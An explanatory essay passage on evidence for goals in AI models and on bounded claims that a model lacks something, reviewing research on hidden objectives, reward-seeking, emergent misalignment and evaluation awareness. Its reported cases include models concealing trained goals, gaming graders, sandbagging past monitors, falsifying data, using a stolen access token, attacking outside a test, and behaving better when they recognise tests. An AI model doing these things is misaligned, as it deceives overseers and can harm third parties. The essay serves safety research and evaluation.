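| A box, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box, last layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence of a representation that the agent uses. The plan for a particular level is in the activations, and the weights contain the skill of making such plans. This skill is also close to the kind of search Hubinger and colleagues have in mind.

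But the researchers changed only the routes, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. To find the goal, they would have to find whatever makes the agent aim for the targets and change it, so that the agent planned routes to something else, such as the corners, on every board. Making the network represent a target on an empty square wouldn't be enough. If the agent then pushed a box there, it would be because it falsely believed the square was a target.

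### A chatbot trained to please its graders

Researchers can get around this difficulty with language models by changing what a model believes and checking whether its behaviour changes as a goal would require. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* to test a goal they had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The intended goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human raters.

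They first trained the model on invented articles and papers about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for instance, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

A model that has learned to put chocolate in recipes writes the same recipes as one that has learned to please reward models and believes that they like chocolate. The researchers could distinguish the two using the five remaining biases, which training had never rewarded the model for exploiting. The model began to exploit them anyway. It also exploited new biases that it read about in a news article while answering an unrelated question, and it did this more often for biases of reward models than for similar biases of mathematicians or academic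 reviewers. These effects were much weaker when the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training.

So the weights held a list of false facts and a tendency to act on them. The model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what reward models score highly, so one goal explains its behaviour better than 52 separate habits do. Marks and colleagues define having an objective as behaving consistently with it in many settings, including new ones, whether or not the model represents it internally. The model had the objective by that definition.

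They had also trained the model to conceal the goal, and they asked four teams who didn't know about it to investigate:

| Team | Access | Found the goal? | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No | More than 70 |

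Team 1 succeeded after one researcher noticed an internal feature related to reward model biases and used it to find the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main collection. Team 3 got the model to continue a supposedly private note about what it should not mention, then searched the data for words from the continuation. Team 4 noticed many odd habits but couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each one directly.

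The training data helped the successful teams by describing the biases in plain words. They would probably find it harder to uncover a goal that had developed gradually from rewards. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since built 56 models for testing such audits, with hidden behaviours that include opposing AI regulation. Anthropic trained three further models to sabotage the company by deleting data or breaking code, mostly only when its own staff use them. That is a disposition with a trigger, but it would look more like a goal if a model that could not delete the data found another way to do damage.

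### Reward-seeking that nobody asked for

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a similar goal that developers had not trained on purpose. They studied OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In such training, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that tries to do the task well behaves identically to one that tries to get a high score.

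To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers used documents rather than a prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to want.

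Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though the same documents said leadership wanted the task done. Someone who saw only these answers would have called the model honest.

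The difference could arise because late models are more easily influenced by any document. Højmark and colleagues checked this using invented preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Over the training run, the model increasingly chose the style the grader preferred, but its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two other parties. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards what it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

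The same model lies or keeps its word depending on which it expects to score well. This meets the requirement for a goal, since the means change with the model's beliefs while the outcome stays the same. It is better evidence than the CoinRun experiment, where the agent may have had only a simple habit of moving right. But it doesn't show that the network carries out a search internally, or whether the model values high scores for their own sake or seeks them to protect something else, such as its present goals, from further training. Researchers could try to tell these two motives apart by convincing the model that a grader will score its work but that nobody will ever use the score to train or select models. A model that wanted scores only as protection would then have no reason to please the grader.

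Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model can do in some situations and not in others. A chatbot might think about graders during a programming task because the task resembles those used in training, but never do so in casual conversation.

*Physics of RL* suggests why this goal might spread. Suppose a model has learned to add extra checks to its code because graders like them. That habit is rewarded only in programming tasks, whereas working out what the grader wants can raise the score in every task. In the essay's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well in many environments. If variety has the same effect in real training as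 in the toy model, developers face a trade-off. Varied levels stopped the CoinRun agent from running past the coin, but varied tasks could make a language model more likely to pursue the score itself.

### Characters in the weights

The experiments on graders fit the idea of a single goal fairly well, but other findings fit the idea of characters better. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, looked for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in the activations of language models. They average the activations from replies that show the trait, do the same for replies that don't, and subtract:

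persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0), though real vectors have thousands of numbers. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes a reply strengthens the trait, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that subtracting it can suppress the trait. The vector is therefore a representation that controls a disposition, but it is not evidence of a goal, since a model can flatter everyone without trying to gain anything by it.

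The vector for a trait may also be specific to the character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* computed vectors for the same traits while the model played different roles and found that the vectors differed. Researchers most want a probe for malice to work when the model is playing a character other than the standard assistant, but a probe they developed on the assistant may work less well in those cases.

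Fine-tuning can change the character permanently, not just for one conversation as a prompt can. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes that nobody had asked for or mentioned. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

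In the most informative control, a model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. Both models learned to write the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. The idea of characters can explain it, because secretly adding a security hole to a stranger's program is something a malicious character would do, while a teacher's request gives a harmless reason to write the same code.

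*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a model that had never had such training. This model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task. One answer was a line of code that displayed the message "join my cult". This format made it hard to separate misaligned answers from insecure code.

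Betley and colleagues describe work by other researchers who found a matching change inside such models. These researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples reduced the misalignment, but that alone doesn't show whether the training removed the persona or masked it.

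Emergent misalignment is therefore a broad change in disposition, probably caused by a change in how strongly the model represents a certain character. Betley and colleagues call the harm "non-goal-directed". A model that sometimes says AI should rule the world isn't necessarily working towards that. To find out, researchers could give it long tasks with many different chances to gain influence and see whether it takes them when that means giving up something else, such as finishing the task.

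A character trait can pass between models through data that doesn't mention it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

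The numbers must have carried some trace of the teacher's prompt, but no person could read "cat" in them. Cloud and colleagues didn't observe the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so whether the numbers contain the trait seems to depend on which model is trained on them. The 2026 paper argues that the effect is a product of LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains small adapters instead of all the weights. That would make the effect less general than it seemed, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which the effect was most reliable. Either way, the student acquired a disposition to talk about cats. This disposition would be closer to a goal if the student also chose a harder task over an easier one because the harder one involved cats.

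Similar doubts apply to claims that language models have stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that when models choose between pairs of outcomes, the choices of larger models fit a single ranking increasingly well. Critics replied that the answers can change with the wording of the questions and the options offered. Even a perfectly consistent ranking would only be a disposition to answer questions in a certain way, which a model could learn from text about people's preferences. Researchers could ask for the ranking while the model plays several different characters, then, without mentioning the ranking, give each character a task in which it can bring about one of the outcomes. If all the characters acted on the same ranking, we could reasonably say that the weights contain the preferences. If each character acted on its own ranking, the preferences would belong to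 the characters, and a developer who had tested only the standard assistant would know little about the others.

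## From "not found" to "not there": claims that a model lacks something

Authors, regulators and developers often want to establish that a model does *not* contain something, such as a novel, a patient's diagnosis, the skill to design a virus or the aim of deceiving its users. No test detects an absence directly, so people infer it from a search that found nothing:

1. If the model had the item, this test would probably have found it.
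2. The test did not find it.
3. So the model probably lacks the item.

Someone who opens a garage door and sees no car can be sure there is no car inside, but seeing no spiders is almost no evidence that there are none. The two inferences differ only in the first premise, that the search would have found the thing if it were there. Most disputes about what a model lacks are also about that premise.

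### How likely the test was to find it

Imagine 100 models, of which 20 have the item, and a test that finds it in 80% of those. The test flags 16 models and misses four. Of the 84 models that pass, four have the item, so for a model that passes, the probability of having it falls from 20% to about 5%. A test that catches only 30% of cases flags six models and misses 14. Of the 94 that pass, 14 have the item, so the probability falls only to about 15%. With a prior probability *P* and a catch rate *s*, and assuming no false alarms,

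P(item | not found) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)]

A second test helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it caught 80% of the models that the first test missed, the probability would drop from 5% to about 1%. If all four of those models had a refusal that caused both tests to miss the item, the probability would stay at 5%.

The catch rate is usually the hardest number to get. Researchers can estimate it by planting an item and checking whether the test finds it, as they did with the password-locked models and in the hidden-objective audit. But the audit had only four teams, too few to estimate a percentage, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

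The prior comes mostly from knowing how developers made the model. If good filtering of the training data lowers the prior to 1%, even the weak test leaves a probability of only 0.7%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, based partly on tests of the current models and partly on experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trained the current ones.

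### How each test can miss

An extraction test misses a text if the tester uses the wrong query, such as too short an opening, or gives up too early. A probing test misses information that is in a form the decoder can't read or in a layer nobody checked.

A *behavioural test* misses a skill that the model isn't trying to use, and a disposition whose trigger never comes up. It can also test something other than the intended model. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, prompts that Anthropic's safeguards flagged never reached its model Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead, and testers had to search the logs to find out. Through the programming interface, they got a refusal. Anthropic sells a later version under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes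 them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If Fable refuses a biology question, the refusal is therefore not evidence that the weights lack the answer.

A *retraining test* misses an item that the developer has hidden separately from everything in the retraining data. It can also mislead unless testers compare how much training the model needs to relearn the item with how much a reference model needs.

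A model that fails even with a long prompt or a powerful decoder is more likely to lack the item than one that fails without such help. Testers should therefore give plenty of help when they want to show that something is missing, but limit it when they want to show that something is there, because help weakens a positive result.

The table gives the most that each negative result permits anyone to conclude.

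| Test | Text | Fact | Skill | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | These queries don't produce it in this many tries | The model doesn't state it when asked in these ways | Very little, because a skill has no fixed wording | Very little, because the model may not state its goal |
| Probing | This decoder can't tell it from unseen text | This decoder can't read it in the layers tested | The network shows no sign of this method, but may use another | This representation is missing, but the goal may take another form |
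| Behavioural | The model treats it like text it has never seen | The model doesn't use it in tasks like these | The model doesn't succeed with this much help, if it was trying | The model doesn't pursue it in situations like these |
| Retraining | Training on other texts doesn't bring it back | No mask shared with the retrained facts hides it | This much training doesn't bring it out, which is strong evidence if a reference model needs as much | Very little, because training can create or remove a goal |

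### No failures in 54,218 tasks

Tests for bad behaviour often consist of many trials, and sometimes the model passes them all. If a model fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/n. After *n* trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%.

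OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra took over each task partway through, and a monitoring program graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. No task received a 4, the grade for behaviour that seemed to belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such grades on similar tasks is below about one in 18,000, which could still mean up to about 55 cases in a million tasks.

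The limit applies only to the monitor's grades, and the monitor may miss some plans. Astra received 34 grades of 3 or higher, for conduct such as extracting a secret access token and reading Slack messages with it, so the monitor can detect less serious misconduct. But apart from false alarms, the monitor had given a 4 only in artificial tests of the monitor itself. If it catches half of the real cases, the limit doubles to about one in 9,000.

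The calculation also gives no useful information about rare triggers. Suppose a model sabotages its work whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one task in ten million. A sample of 54,218 tasks has about a 99.5% chance of not containing it, so the model would almost certainly pass. But anyone who knew the phrase could set off the sabotage every time.

Even without a hidden trigger, a model that never misbehaves in one test may misbehave in a slightly different one. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking challenges and planted an easier target that was off limits. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of trials at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident.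 When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 trials, including offering harmful code to an open-source project under a fake identity. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 trials. A tester who had run only 100 trials with the more explicit instructions would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no malicious actions. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks in its test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

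### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers support the decision. A developer who argues inability is claiming that the model lacks a skill, and one who argues trustworthiness usually has to claim that it lacks a bad aim. A control argument can work even if the model has both.

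*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, for instance by showing that a system stays below certain capability thresholds. It predicted that these arguments would fail in the long run as systems crossed the thresholds. This has already happened in cybersecurity with Astra, the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls Critical, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked this ability, so it based the case for release on the model's training, monitoring and other safeguards.

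A developer who still wants to argue that a model lacks an ability needs good elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model. The clearest example is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before it published the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model as they thought a malicious user might. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach High capability even after this training.

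Both the training and the web could supply knowledge, so this was not strictly a retraining test. If the model had reached the threshold, that would not have shown that the skill was already in the original weights. But the model fell short even with so much help, which is good evidence that the original weights lacked the skill too. This evidence is specific to the methods OpenAI used, and an attacker with better training tasks might get further. Wallace and colleagues also found that gpt-oss might slightly extend the biological capabilities of models that anyone could already download. That finding matters for deciding whether to release the weights, but it concerns how much harm a release would add, not what the weights lack.

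Claiming that a model lacks a skill also requires deciding in advance what would count as finding it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, in which experts used the model to produce research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's next biology threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. The experts also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the scores may understate what it can do.

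All these tests assume that the model is trying. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to do badly on purpose, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch this. Results from password-locked models suggest that fine-tuning often recovers the hidden skill, provided the testers can recognise or demonstrate good work. So evidence that a model lacks a skill depends partly on evidence that it isn't trying to hide that skill. Evidence that a model lacks bad aims also depends partly on what it can do, since a model good at concealment could pass tests for bad aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes separate claims about hidden capabilities and hidden misalignment, and lists as a limitation that the hidden capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

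### Showing that a model lacks a bad aim

Pushing a model as hard as possible is the right way to look for a skill, because one clear success is enough to show that the model has it, but it is often the wrong way to look for an aim. Training a model to do harm, for example, may give it an aim it didn't have before. The relevant evidence for an aim is how the model behaves without that pressure, across the situations it will meet. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) accordingly defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause harm, not of specific capabilities.

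A model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days, and said that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. If we discard half of n trials because the model recognised them as tests, finding no failures in the rest limits the failure rate to about 6/n instead of 3/n. If the model recognises every test of a certain kind, those tests set no limit on the rate. If it also recognises some tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, even 6/n is too low.

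A model may also represent that it is being tested without using this to decide what to do. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could apparently distinguish most tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% or less in three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since awareness could make a model more careful or, if it thinks nothing is real, more reckless.

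*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost unbelievably honest, with practically no cheating in most test environments. In a small experiment in one environment where it did cheat, adding a line to the prompt that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated again on a different task with exploitable flaws. The post calls these results very tentative, but they are a good reason not to take a near-zero rate on one benchmark as proof of honesty.

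By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made worse safety decisions in tests than in similar real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. An accurate description of what the test measured improved its results, and a false one made them worse. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

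Bad behaviour in a test is still important evidence even if the model believes the situation is unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the hacking test it was taking. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. A model that makes this mistake could do the same damage in ordinary use. Good behaviour under the same belief is much weaker evidence, because it may disappear when the model thinks the stakes are real.

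Developers have tried to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes replaying real conversations with the new model, and the 54,218 tasks came from a simulation of this kind. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work. After OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor. This is better evidence for the comparison between the two models than for a claim that Astra has no bad aims. It also seems difficult to train the awareness away. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes removing every example that showed it from part of the training data, but the awareness still rose during training.

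### When anyone can download the weights

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can filter prompts, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if someone finds a way around the safeguards. How the whole system behaves under attack then matters more than what the weights could do on their own. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses this control, and anyone can remove the filters and fine-tune the model. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss therefore argues that testing should cover the changes a malicious person could feasibly make.

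Once a model's weights are published, the relevant test for a dangerous skill is retraining by the best available method, including training that supplies missing knowledge. Probing for private facts also matters more, because people with the weights can see the model's activations, which users of a hosted chatbot normally can't. Nobody can recall published weights, so a claim that they lack something also has to hold up against methods invented later. The absence of a bad aim is less reassuring after release, because a user can train one into a copy, but it still matters to everyone who runs the original unchanged.

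### Claims with stated limits

Nobody can try every prompt, decoder and training method, so if developers had to prove absence, they could never say that a model lacks anything. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never fall, but they can state the load it should carry and how they tested it. Someone who claims that a model lacks something can similarly state what they looked for, under what conditions, with how much effort, and which reference model they used.

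For instance, the claim that a model "no longer knows how to make biological weapons" after unlearning is too broad to test. A bounded claim might read: "On these 1,000 virology questions, in multiple-choice and written form, the model does no better than chance. Over 10,000 steps of fine-tuning with the best of four methods, it learned the subject no faster than a model we trained without virology data." Someone deciding whether to publish the weights can compare those 10,000 steps with how many an attacker could run, and a researcher with a fifth method can see which part of the claim to challenge.

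Bounded claims about goals are harder to make, because there is rarely a reference model and nobody may have thought to test the conditions that matter. A developer can still report the situations tested, the number of trials, how often the model recognised them as tests and how often the method finds planted goals. If this evidence is too weak to justify releasing the model, the developer needs controls that would work even if the model had the goal.

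Stating the limits of a claim also makes it easier to revise. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after developers and testers disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
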